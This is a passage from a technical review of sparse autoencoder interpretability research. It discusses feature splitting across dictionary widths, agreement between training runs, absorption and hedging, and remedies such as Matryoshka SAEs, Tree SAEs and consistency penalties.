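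This argument works only if features are no harder to recover from the artificial data than from real data. All of these tests use random directions, or directions spread out without regard to frequency. But in the toy networks that Liu and colleagues trained, the most common features had nearly perpendicular directions, and the rarer ones overlapped more. If language models do the same, random directions make common features harder to recover than they are in real data, and may make rare ones easier.

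The results also depend on settings that nobody can measure in a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say they don't know the right number of features, amount of correlation or depth of hierarchy, and that real networks may have properties no one has thought to include. Choi and colleagues say it is unclear which of their 16 settings is most realistic. The choice matters, because a TopK SAE's score ranged from 0.98 to 0.18 even among the settings with equal frequencies.

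Improvements on artificial data carry over to language models to some extent. Vafaii and colleagues trained BeFOND with 524,288 latents on 50 million tokens from Gemma 2 2B and used its best single latent to classify text in 113 tasks. Its average accuracy was 78.9%, against 77.4% for the best SAE trained on the same number of tokens. BeFOND needed only about 6 million tokens to match Google's SAE of the same width, which was trained on 8 billion. However, the tasks cover concepts common enough to have labelled datasets, so they don't test whether the gain on the rarest quarter of SynthSAEBench carries over.

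Choi and colleagues found a possible way to estimate recovery when the true features are unknown, which is to measure the agreement between dictionaries trained from different random starting points. Across their artificial settings, this agreement had a correlation of 0.90 with how well the dictionaries matched the true directions. On two language models and two vision models, the average matched cosine between runs was 0.84 for ConSDL and 0.73 for TopK. Agreement can still be misleading, because different runs may mix the same correlated features in the same way. Duplicate latents can also inflate it. When Choi and colleagues removed the penalty on similar latents, agreement on Pythia-160M was 0.84, but it fell to 0.79 after they discarded near-copies, which made up 29% of the dictionary.

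## What happens to a feature when the dictionary grows?

The threshold for Claude 3 Sonnet describes which concepts gain a latent as dictionaries get wider, but not what happens to the latents that narrower dictionaries already had. Those latents may divide, so that several latents for a city's districts replace the one for the city. Or the wider dictionary may keep the latents for common features and add new ones for rarer features. The threshold is consistent with both, because a district appears in text less often than the whole city, so a wider dictionary has latents for rarer things in either case. But if latents mostly divide, a broad concept that has a latent at one width may not have one at the next.

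### Broad latents that split

Bricken and colleagues (2023) reported feature splitting in a very small language model. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites one of their examples, a latent for base64, which is a way of writing arbitrary data as ordinary characters. A wider dictionary had three latents in its place: one for letters in base64 text, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ASCII text.

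Templeton and colleagues found the same pattern in Sonnet. Their 1-million-latent dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, which split into two in the 4-million dictionary and eleven in the 34-million one. The narrower latents had directions close to the original's. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of latents about earthquakes nearby, and none of the nearest latents in the smallest dictionary seemed related to earthquakes. So a larger dictionary can both split existing latents and add new ones in the same region, but examples like these don't show which is more common.

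### Swapping latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues developed a way to test whether a latent from a wider dictionary carries information that a narrower one lacks. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, and moved latents from wider dictionaries into narrower ones. If adding a latent lowers the narrower dictionary's reconstruction error, the latent carries new information, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the dictionary already represented that information and now adds it twice, so they call it a reconstruction latent.

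Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so a latent was classed as novel if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the narrower dictionary. When latents from the 1,536-latent dictionary were added one at a time to the 768-latent one, the novel latents tended to lower the error and the others tended to raise it.

One novel latent in the 1,536-latent dictionary fired on the phrase "make sure". The closest directions in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. The smaller dictionary's error exceeded the larger one's by 0.77 where this latent was active and by 0.48 elsewhere.

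They linked each reconstruction latent to every similar latent in the narrower dictionary, then swapped each linked group as a whole. Adding the novel latents raised L0 and lowered the error. Swapping the groups then lowered L0, on average, and lowered the error further. They could move gradually from 768 latents to 12,288 by repeating these two steps.

At the first of these steps, the larger dictionary seems to have mostly added new features. It had 768 more latents than the smaller one, and 657 of its latents had no close counterpart there. But the shortcut can count a combination of old features as a new one. An equal mixture of two perpendicular directions has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so it barely counts as a reconstruction latent. An equal mixture of three has a cosine of 0.58 with each and counts as novel, even if the smaller dictionary already had all three directions.

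### Latents made of other latents

Some reconstruction latents were close to several latents in the narrower dictionary, which does not fit the idea of one broad latent dividing into parts. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, and it uses two of them to describe a blue square. If the dictionary has nine latents, it can have one for every combination of colour and shape, so a blue square needs only one.

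A sparsity penalty favours latents that combine features, such as one for "blue square", over separate latents for each feature. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, the separate latents fire with a total strength of 2 on a blue square, while the combined latent reconstructs it equally well with a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The combined latent also fires less often. With three equally common colours and three equally common shapes, chosen independently, "blue" occurs on a third of inputs and "blue square" on a ninth. A dictionary can therefore gain rarer latents without recovering any rarer features.

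To look for such combinations in GPT-2, they trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. It approximates each direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ as a sum of a few more basic directions $\mathbf{m}_j$:

$$\mathbf{d}_i \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_{j=1}^{2{,}304} g_{ij}\,\mathbf{m}_j$$

On average, about four of the 2,304 weights $g_{ij}$ were above zero for each latent. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system broke down into parts for mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities.

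As a check, they gave a language model the explanations of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the latent from five candidates. The model chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. When they replaced each part with the most similar direction from such a dictionary and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE's reconstruction got only slightly worse.

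"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" concludes that no dictionary width gives canonical units, meaning a set of features that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. Narrow dictionaries miss information, and wide ones contain features that are combinations of simpler ones. The paper recommends trying several widths and choosing whichever suits the task.

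There is convincing evidence that narrow dictionaries are incomplete, as addition predicts. The evidence from the meta-SAE is more ambiguous. It explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, and its 2,304 parts were too few for each of the 49,152 latents to have its own. If the Einstein latent were a sum of general features and a direction specific to Einstein, the meta-SAE would find the general features and leave the rest unexplained. Its result therefore doesn't show that GPT-2 lacks a separate feature for Einstein.

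### Directions that persist

Peng and colleagues argue that larger dictionaries add new features to those found by smaller ones. Their recovery theorem implies that wider dictionaries should keep the most prevalent features of narrower ones. In their test on two embedding models, 73% of directions at width 4,096 for Gemini Embedding 2 and 69% for Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B had a match in every larger dictionary.

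For comparison, the table gives these figures for Gemini alongside the agreement between two dictionaries of the same width that started from different random weights.

| Width | Matched at the same width, different seed | Matched in every larger dictionary | Number matched in every larger dictionary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 512 | 92% | 59% | 303 |
| 4,096 | 87% | 73% | 2,974 |
| 32,768 | 54% | 48% | 15,881 |

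At width 32,768, changing the width cost hardly more matches than changing the seed, so most of the mismatch between widths may have nothing to do with splitting. The smallest dictionary is different. Nearly all of its directions reappeared with a new seed, but two fifths failed to appear in at least one larger dictionary. Those directions were reproducible and still did not last, as one would expect if a small dictionary has to merge features that a larger one can separate. (The comparison is not quite even, because a direction at width 512 had to match in eight larger dictionaries and one at 32,768 in only two.)

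One latent in the 4,096-latent dictionary was such a merger, firing on texts about data transformation, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films. The largest dictionary divided it into separate latents for these subjects, but the original latent had never represented a single concept. In the largest dictionary, a question about whether Autobots are stronger than Decepticons (two groups of robots in the films) activated the latent for the films but not the one for the word "transform".

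Prevalence, measured by how many texts a latent fired strongly on, predicted persistence well in the wider dictionaries. At widths of 16,384 to 65,536, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more prevalent than a randomly chosen non-persistent one about 80% to 92% of the time. The relationship was weaker in the smallest dictionaries.

Peng and colleagues also compared their SAEs with k-means, a method that puts each text into exactly one cluster. Adding clusters divided the texts into smaller groups throughout. Wider SAEs had about as many broad latents as narrower SAEs, plus a longer tail of specific ones. This difference arises partly because cluster shares must add up to 100%, while an SAE can use both a broad and a narrow latent on the same text.

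Two random directions in thousands of dimensions almost never have a cosine as high as 0.7, the match threshold. But at a cosine of 0.7, one direction accounts for only 49% of the other's squared length, so a latent can change substantially and still count as a match. Matching latents by when they fired, with a correlation of at least 0.7, lowered the persistent share at width 4,096 to 60% for Gemini and 66% for Nemotron.

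### Words that begin with "a"

Following one broad concept across widths shows why a latent's direction and its firing can lead to different conclusions. Peng and colleagues embedded 200,000 common English words separately. At every width, they selected the latent that best identified words beginning with "a", and others for "ab", "ap" and so on. The table shows the share of words in each of three groups on which the selected Gemini latents fired.

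| Width | Latent | "ab-" words | "ap-" words | "as-" words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 512 | "a-" | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | "a-" | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 2,048 | Best latent for each group | 87% | 89% | 78% |
| 131,072 | "a-" | 95% | 93% | 98% |
| 131,072 | Best latent for each group | 75% | 80% | 77% |

At width 2,048, the broad latent had stopped firing on most of these words and narrower latents fired instead, a case of absorption. At width 131,072, the dictionary had a working latent for "a-" as well as the narrower ones. Comparing only widths 512 and 2,048 would miss this recovery and suggest that the concept had split. Several other letters showed the same pattern of absorption and recovery.

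At width 2,048, the "a-" latent still pointed in almost the same direction as the largest dictionary's "a-" latent. Counting matched directions would therefore class it as persistent, even though it missed about three quarters of the words beginning with "ab". The more specific latents did change direction. The "ab-" latent at width 2,048 was a mixture of the largest dictionary's "ab-" and "a-" directions. Calling it a mixture assumes that the largest dictionary's latents are the real features, which are unknown. Peng and colleagues used those latents as stand-ins for them.

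They attribute the loss and return of the broad latent to the number of latents available for a family of features. For example, suppose that half of a set of texts about pets are about dogs and half are about cats. Each text's vector is the sum of a "pet" direction and a "dog" or "cat" direction, and all three directions are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. The best arrangements are as follows.

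| Latents for the family | Directions | Active per text | Squared error | A latent for all pets? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Mostly pet, some dog and cat | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Pet + dog, pet + cat | 1 | 0 | No |
| 3 | Pet, dog, cat | 2 | 0 | Yes |

In this simple case, the third latent doesn't reduce the error and makes the description less sparse, so training doesn't favor adding it. It becomes useful when the strengths of "pet" and "dog" vary independently. If each strength is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a single latent for the pair leaves an eighth of the vector's squared length unexplained, on average, while two separate latents explain all of it. Whether the broad latent returns therefore depends on whether the SAE can use another active latent per text, as well as on the SAE's width.

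The experiments support this. When Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries use 128 latents per text, as many as the largest used, the dip at middle widths disappeared. They suggest that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active latents.

I find this plausible, but allowing more active latents has drawbacks. A dictionary that activates 128 of its 512 latents on every text is using a quarter of them, which is not very sparse. Raising the limit also didn't consistently make directions more persistent. At width 32,768, going from 64 to 128 active latents lowered the persistent share from 48% to 39% for Gemini and raised it from 39% to 42% for Nemotron.

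### Do different runs find the same latents?

If dictionaries recover real features, SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights should learn the same ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on the small language model Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. The test was strict, counting a latent as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same latent in the other dictionary, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Across nine SAEs, about 35% of an average dictionary's latents appeared in none of the others.

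Some of the unshared latents had good explanations. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation predicted with 87% accuracy whether it would fire on a text. So a single run can miss concepts that another run with the same width and text covers.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They also used TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, but with half as many latents and on a different part of the model. They paired latents one to one across separate runs, and the average cosine between paired directions was about 0.80. Latents that fired more often agreed more closely.

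| Firings per million tokens | Latents | Average cosine with counterpart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–27,000 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 27,000–592,000 | 33 | 0.96 |

Individual values varied widely around the averages, especially among rare latents. In the two rarest groups the standard deviation was close to 0.3, so some rare latents must have had close counterparts while others had almost none.

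Song and colleagues reproduced the trend with artificial data. In one test, they divided 800 features into ten equal groups with Zipfian frequencies and trained an SAE with only 80 latents. The number of latents each group received scaled as its frequency to the power of 1.4. By that formula, the most common group would get about 38 latents for its 80 features, and the rarest would get one or two. When a group gets so few latents, separate runs can easily learn different features or different mixtures of them.

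More frequent latents are not always more likely to be shared between runs. In the dictionaries that shared 42% of their latents, the most frequent latents appeared in every run and the rarest in only one. But between these extremes, many unshared latents fired more often than the shared ones, and firing frequency seemed to fall as agreement rose. The stricter test and the different part of the model may explain the conflict with Song and colleagues' results, but nobody has tested this.

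Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 to measure how consistently individual latents reappear across runs. About half the latents in a dictionary reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about a tenth reappeared in at most 5%. The stable latents fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and the unstable ones on 0.18%. Rarity does not fully explain why the unstable latents mattered less, because removing them damaged the reconstruction less than removing stable ones even when four times as many were removed to compensate for their lower frequency.

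With longer training, the share of unstable latents fell at first, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents differed between runs but spanned much the same lower-dimensional part of the activation space. In an artificial test with 32 dimensions, they confined 20 of 100 features to a single plane. Latents for the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because there were many equally good ways to divide the plane. A concept in such a region could therefore lack its own latent in most runs, even though every run captured the region.

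They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply, although explanations could still score well, as Heap and colleagues had found for Pythia. The random model processed the same kind of text, so the text's statistics alone were not enough to make the latents reproducible. This suggests that stable latents reflect something the trained model learned.

### What separates division from addition

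Division alone can't explain novel latents, and addition alone can't explain why two fifths of the smallest dictionary's directions did not persist. Each account can partly explain the examples that favor the other. For instance, the eleven San Francisco latents might be final units, or they might be mixtures of "San Francisco" with more specific features that a less sparse dictionary would separate.

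The agreement between runs also fits both. As Gemini's dictionaries grew from 512 to 32,768 latents, the number of latents that two runs shared rose from 470 to 17,856, as expected if dictionaries accumulate real features and fill the remaining places less consistently. The share fell from 92% to 54%, which by itself looks like divergence.

The return of the broad "a-" latent is harder to explain by division, because a dictionary that only divides latents should never regain a broad one alongside the narrow ones. Broad and narrow latents coexist in other cases too. In Gemini's largest dictionary, Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs in which one latent usually fired whenever a narrower one did, such as "food" with "potatoes", and "potatoes" with "hash browns".

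These results come from embedding models, which give a whole text one vector. A language model's vector for a single token also has to carry information for predicting the next token, and its features may combine differently. Leask and colleagues studied a language model, but L0 stayed between 35 and 44 while the width of their dictionaries grew 128-fold. Splitting would be expected under those conditions even if the broad features were real. Peng and colleagues predict that Sonnet's dictionaries are too sparse in the same way. Testing this would require varying width and L0 separately on a language model and checking whether a latent like the one for San Francisco comes back.

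## When does one latent take over part of another's concept?

As a dictionary gets wider, a broad latent can stop firing on many of its concept's occurrences while keeping its direction, as the latent for words beginning with "a" did at middle widths. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this failure absorption and showed that it follows from rewarding sparsity when one feature occurs only together with another. Absorption requires the narrower concept to have its own latent. A concept too rare to have one can distort a broad latent in a different way, called hedging.

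### A latent that misses "short"

Chanin and colleagues studied first letters because the right answer is known for every word. They gave Gemma 2 2B some example words with their first letters, followed by a new word. They trained a linear classifier, called a probe, for each letter on the activation vectors at the new word. For each probe, they then found the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's direction. In Google's Gemma Scope dictionaries, which had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, these latents never identified first letters as well as the probes did.

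One of these dictionaries has a latent that appears to fire on words beginning with S, with an F1 of 0.81. But it does not fire on "short", which the probe classifies correctly. Instead, a different latent fires, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants. The "short" latent's direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly on "short" as the main latent does on other words, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction.

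The model also uses the S direction in the "short" latent. Setting the latent to zero reduced the model's preference for the answer "S" far more than zeroing any other latent did. When Chanin and colleagues removed the S direction from the latent before zeroing the latent, zeroing no longer had much effect.

Someone who looked only at the main latent's strongest activations would see words beginning with S and have no reason to suspect that it fails to fire on other such words. The description test used on Sonnet would also miss this.

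### What absorption saves

Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial features in perpendicular directions, one present on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features were independent, an SAE with four latents recovered them all. Then they made one of the rarer features occur only with the common one. The common feature's latent kept the correct direction but stopped firing whenever the rarer feature was present. The rarer feature's latent now added both directions.

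Counting active latents shows why. Suppose a parent feature is present on 10% of inputs and a child feature on 2%, always with the parent.

| Features present | Share of inputs | Active latents, separate | Active latents, absorption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Parent only | 8% | 1 | 1 |
| Parent and child | 2% | 2 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Both arrangements reconstruct every input perfectly, but absorption uses 0.02 fewer latents per input, which is the child's frequency. With absorption, the parent's latent does not fire on two of every ten occurrences of its concept, so its recall falls to 80%.

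The change can also happen gradually. Let $\delta$ be the share of the parent's direction that the child's latent takes over, and let $p_P$ and $p_C$ be the two frequencies. Chanin and colleagues prove that the total firing strength, which an L1 penalty charges for, averages

$$(p_P - p_C) + p_C(2-\delta)$$

This falls at a constant rate of $p_C$ as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1. The proof assumes that the child's direction can grow longer without penalty. If all directions must have length 1, the child's latent fires at $\sqrt{2}$, like the "blue square" latent, and the reduction from full absorption is only $(2-\sqrt{2})\,p_C$, about 59% as large. TopK and BatchTopK have no such penalty, but absorption frees a place among the active latents for another latent. Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern with BatchTopK.

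So the benefit of absorption is 20 times larger for a child that occurs on 2% of inputs than for one that occurs on 0.1%, but it is positive for every child with a latent, however rare. The main drawback is also proportional to the child's frequency. If the parent's strength varies, a single latent can't adjust the two features separately, but the resulting error arises only when the child is present. The child's frequency therefore doesn't affect whether the benefit outweighs this drawback. Frequency should matter mainly by determining how quickly training reaches absorption and whether the child has a latent in the first place.

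Absorption was only partial when the parent's strength varied in the artificial data. With both features at full strength, the parent's latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1, and it shut off completely when the parent's strength fell to 0.75. Absorption can also occur without a perfect hierarchy. With the parent absent from 5% of the child's occurrences, the parent's latent fired at only 0.67 when both features were present.

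This reasoning predicts more absorption in wider dictionaries, because they have latents for rarer children. Suppose a parent's occurrences are divided among 1,000 words whose frequencies follow Zipf's law with $s = 1$. If the ten most common words have latents that fully absorb the parent, the parent's latent misses 39% of those occurrences. If the 100 most common words have such latents, it misses 69%.

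### How much absorption is there?

To measure absorption in real dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues used the following procedure for each letter:

- They identified the letter's main latent, or several latents if adding another raised F1 by more than 0.03. One dictionary, for example, had separate latents for "L" and "l".
- They collected the words that the probe classified correctly but on which all of these latents were silent.
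- For each such word, they estimated how much the model's preference for the right letter depended on each active latent.
- They counted a case of absorption if the most important latent pointed at least slightly along the probe's direction (a cosine above 0.025) and was well ahead of the next most important one.

The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words that the probe classified correctly. It is probably an underestimate because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents share the parent's direction. It also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the first letter to a later token.

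Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some they trained on two other models. The absorption rate was higher in wider dictionaries, as predicted, and in those with a lower L0. The test counts each vocabulary item once, however common it is. Common words are the most likely to have their own latents, so the share of occurrences that a first-letter latent misses in running text may be higher than the measured rate.

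Raising L0 reduces absorption but creates other errors. First-letter latents had high precision and low recall at low L0, and low precision and high recall at high L0. Averaged over letters, F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. Rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0 tested, possibly because they have few true cases to outweigh false firings.

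### Testing the effect of frequency on letters

In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the absorption rate of each of the 26 letters with how often that letter's feature occurs. The Pearson correlation, which measures how well a straight line fits, was 0.30 and not statistically significant (p = 0.135). With only 26 letters, the data are compatible with any correlation from about −0.10 to 0.62. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.40 and just reached significance (p = 0.041). Rare letters such as Q, J and X had absorption rates below 10%.

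The direction of the result fits the idea that frequency encourages absorption, but the test is indirect. The incentive for absorption depends on the frequency of the child, such as the word "short", while Jin and colleagues used the frequency of the parent, the letter S. A common letter has more words that could absorb it, but it also occurs more often, so the share of its occurrences that are absorbed need not be higher.

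Jin and colleagues ran this test because they worried that the penalty they propose to reduce absorption might be too weak for rare features. But they label the SAE they measured as a plain BatchTopK dictionary for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The correlation therefore seems to describe absorption without the penalty, which makes it more relevant to the incentive than to their worry about the penalty.

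A more direct test would use words instead of letters. For every word beginning with S, one could record its frequency in the SAE's training text, whether it has its own latent, and whether the S latent fires on it. If frequency matters only because it determines which words have latents, then frequency should not predict absorption among words that have their own latent.

### When the rare concept has no latent

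*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studied SAEs that are too narrow to give each of two correlated features its own latent. When only one of the features has a latent, training mixes part of the other feature into it because doing so lowers the squared error. Ideally, the latent would represent only one feature.

A simplified case shows how much of the missing feature leaks in. Suppose the latent fires with strength 1 exactly when feature A is present, and feature B has no latent. The SAE can then add only two different amounts of B's direction, one when A is present and one when it is absent. The squared error is smallest when each amount equals B's average in that situation. The decoder's bias, which the SAE adds to every reconstruction, supplies B's average without A. The latent has to supply the difference:

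$$\text{leak} = P(B \mid A) - P(B \mid \text{not } A)$$

*Feature Hedging* reports experiments on four such cases, using an SAE with one latent and two perpendicular features. The formula agrees with the results.

| Relation between A and B | B's frequency with A | B's frequency without A | Predicted leak | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | No leak, but the bias contains 0.2 of B |
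| B only occurs with A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | Latent contains about a quarter as much B as A |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Some B, unless the L1 penalty is high |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | A negative amount of B |

The leak in the second row is slightly larger than predicted because a real latent also fires more strongly when B is present. A higher L1 penalty can prevent the leak only in the third row, where including B makes the latent fire on extra inputs.

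By this formula, a very rare feature hardly affects the broad latent. If A occurs once in 1,000 tokens and B once in a million, always with A, the leak is 0.001, which is too small to detect B from. The largest leaks come from missing features that accompany a large share of A's occurrences. Even many small leaks may not add up to much, because leaks in perpendicular directions add up slowly. For example, 100 missing features that each accompany 1% of A's occurrences, and never occur without A, produce a combined leak of length 0.1.

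Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso looked for hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and continuing to train it. If the old latents had contained parts of the new latents' features, the extra training should remove those parts. They therefore measured how far the old decoder directions shifted along the new ones, compared with their shift along random directions. They looked only at the decoder because absorption changes a parent latent's encoder but not its decoder. In one example, they added a single latent, which came to fire on style sheet links in web page code. The existing latent that changed most fired on "rel", an attribute used in such links.

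On Gemma 2 2B, this measure was much higher for dictionaries with 4,096 or fewer latents, and it stayed above zero even at 65,536. But part of the trend may come from the method, because adding 64 latents makes a dictionary of 128 latents 50% larger and a dictionary of 65,536 only 0.1% larger. In the large dictionary, most of the old latents are probably only weakly related to any new one, which lowers the average.

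### Two meanings of "absorbed"

Saying that a common concept's latent has "absorbed" a rare concept could refer to two opposite situations. In absorption as Chanin and colleagues define it, the rare concept has its own latent, which takes over part of the common concept. In hedging, the rare concept has no latent, and the common concept's latent includes part of the rare concept's direction.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
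| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the rare concept have a latent? | Yes | No |
| Effect on the common concept's latent | Stops firing on the rare cases | Adds some of the rare concept's direction |
| What training gains | Fewer active latents | Lower squared error |
| In a wider dictionary | More severe | Less severe |
| Relation required between the concepts | The rare one nearly always occurs with the common one | Any correlation |

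A concept that is too rare to get its own latent can leak slightly into a broader latent. If a wider dictionary gives the concept its own latent, the broader latent can instead stop firing on examples of that concept. The frequency a concept needs to get its own latent therefore affects common concepts as well as rare ones.

### Allowing too few active latents

An SAE can have enough latents in total and still be unable to use enough of them on one input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, show that this has much the same effect as hedging. They generated vectors from five perpendicular features, with an average of two active at a time, and correlated one feature with the other four. An SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 recovered all the features. They then started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. Training moved it away from that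 solution, and the latents for the other four features each gained a component of the feature correlated with them, which was negative when the correlation was negative.

If an SAE can't activate a latent for every feature present, the active latents can lower the error by including the average contribution of the features left out. In a larger test with 50 features, about 11 were active at a time. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the correct directions had an error of 4.88. Training therefore favours the wrong dictionary, and comparing the two SAEs by reconstruction error at equal sparsity would also select it.

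When L0 was too low, all the latents learned mixtures of features, especially the latents for common features. When L0 was too high, at 18, the SAE also learned mixtures, but many latents were still correct. An SAE whose L0 was gradually lowered from 20 to 11 during training learned the right features, but one whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 did not fully recover.

In a real model, nobody knows how many features are active. Mixing the same features into many latents makes their decoder directions more alike, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose training SAEs at several values of L0 and choosing the one whose decoder directions are least similar on average. On artificial data, average similarity was lowest at the correct L0. On Gemma 2 2B, it was lowest at about the L0 where small sets of latents classified text best. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0. If so, dictionaries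 that look incomplete may already have latents for common concepts, but with other concepts mixed in during training, and adding more latents would not fix this.

### Training on nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE counters absorption by training several dictionaries of increasing size, each contained in the next. Its loss adds up their reconstruction errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \beta_m \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_m \rVert_2^2$$

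Here $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone, and the weights $\beta_m$ are all 1 in the standard version. Suppose the smallest dictionary has a latent for "starts with S", and only a larger one has a latent for "short". If the S latent doesn't activate on "short", the smallest dictionary can't reconstruct the S direction for that token, which raises the loss.

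The method greatly reduces absorption. Jin and colleagues compared it with other methods on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100. The table gives averages over five runs, except for the dead latent figures. The output score is 1 if replacing the activation vectors with the SAE's reconstruction leaves the model's predictions unchanged, and 0 if it damages the predictions as much as setting the vectors to zero.

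| Dictionary | Absorption rate | Output score | Dead latents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BatchTopK | 19.1% | 0.9621 | 0.06% |
| Matryoshka | 3.6% | 0.9597 | 0.10% |
| OrtSAE | 8.2% | 0.9615 | 4.61% |
| BatchTopK with consistency penalty | 6.6% | 0.9628 | 0.90% |

The Matryoshka SAE had the lowest absorption but slightly worse reconstruction. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) point out in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that it also takes more computation to train, because it computes several reconstructions.

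A less obvious drawback of Matryoshka SAEs is hedging. Their smallest dictionaries are very narrow, so they mix features they have no latent for into the latents they do have. Absorption changes the parent latent's encoder so that the latent fires less when the child is present, whereas hedging makes it fire more. *Feature Hedging* therefore proposes giving the smaller dictionaries less weight, so that the two errors partly cancel. In an artificial case with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary gave almost perfect latents.

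Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso used five nested dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, with between 128 and 32,768 latents. They reduced the weight by a quarter at each step from the largest dictionary to the smallest, which left the smallest with about 32% of the largest one's weight. This improved several scores over both a standard Matryoshka SAE and an ordinary SAE, including how well single latents classified text, and absorption remained low. But removing unwanted correlations by switching off latents worked better when the smaller dictionaries had more weight, and they could not explain why. No single set of weights can cancel both errors for every feature, because features differ in how often they occur together.

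### Giving latents parents

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the dictionary. It assigns latents to parents during training, and a child can fire only if its parent does. If "short" is a child of "starts with S", it can't fire in place of its parent. The loss also requires the upper levels of the tree to reconstruct the vector without the lower ones, as in a Matryoshka SAE.

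A hierarchy based only on which latents fire together can link unrelated concepts. In one of Cao and colleagues' trees, a latent for words like "today" and "morning" fired weakly whenever another latent fired on "Republican" or "Democrat". The usual test checks only whether one latent always fires when the other does, so the political latent would count as a more specific kind of time latent. Cao and colleagues therefore also check that both latents' directions match the direction of a probe trained to detect the narrower concept.

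On GPT-2 Small, Tree SAEs with about 24,000 latents had about as little absorption as Matryoshka SAEs and clearly less than TopK SAEs. They also reconstructed the activation vectors better than either. Their main disadvantage is that many of their latents are dead, because a latent can get stuck under a parent that rarely fires. Periodically moving dead latents to more active parents reduces their number. In a four-level tree trained without this step, 8% of the latents on one level were dead.

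The tree protects rare concepts less than common ones. To become a parent, a latent must fire at least once in 50,000 tokens, because Cao and colleagues consider rarer features too specific to divide further. A latent for a small town that fires less often than this could not have children for the town's streets. Each latent also has only one parent. "Short" is an adjective and begins with S, but the tree can directly keep only one of those two broader latents firing on it.

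### Penalizing inconsistent latents

Jin and colleagues leave the dictionary's structure alone and add a penalty for representing the same feature with different latents on different inputs. For each latent $i$, they find the latent $j$ with the most similar direction and add

$$\rho_{ij}^2\left(\lVert \mathbf{z}_i \rVert_2 + \lVert \mathbf{z}_j \rVert_2\right)$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine between the two directions, or 0 if it is negative, and $\mathbf{z}_i$ lists the latent's firing strengths over a whole batch of tokens.

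The earlier example shows how this reverses the incentive. Among 100 inputs, the parent occurs on ten and the child on two of those. With separate latents of length 1, the lists' lengths add up to $\sqrt{10} + \sqrt{2} = 4.58$. With absorption, the parent's latent fires on eight inputs and the child's fires at $\sqrt{2}$ on two, so the total is $\sqrt{8} + 2 = 4.83$. An L1 penalty would be 12 for separate latents and 10.8 for absorption. The factor $\rho^2$ strengthens the effect because it is 0 for the separate directions and 0.5 for the overlapping ones.

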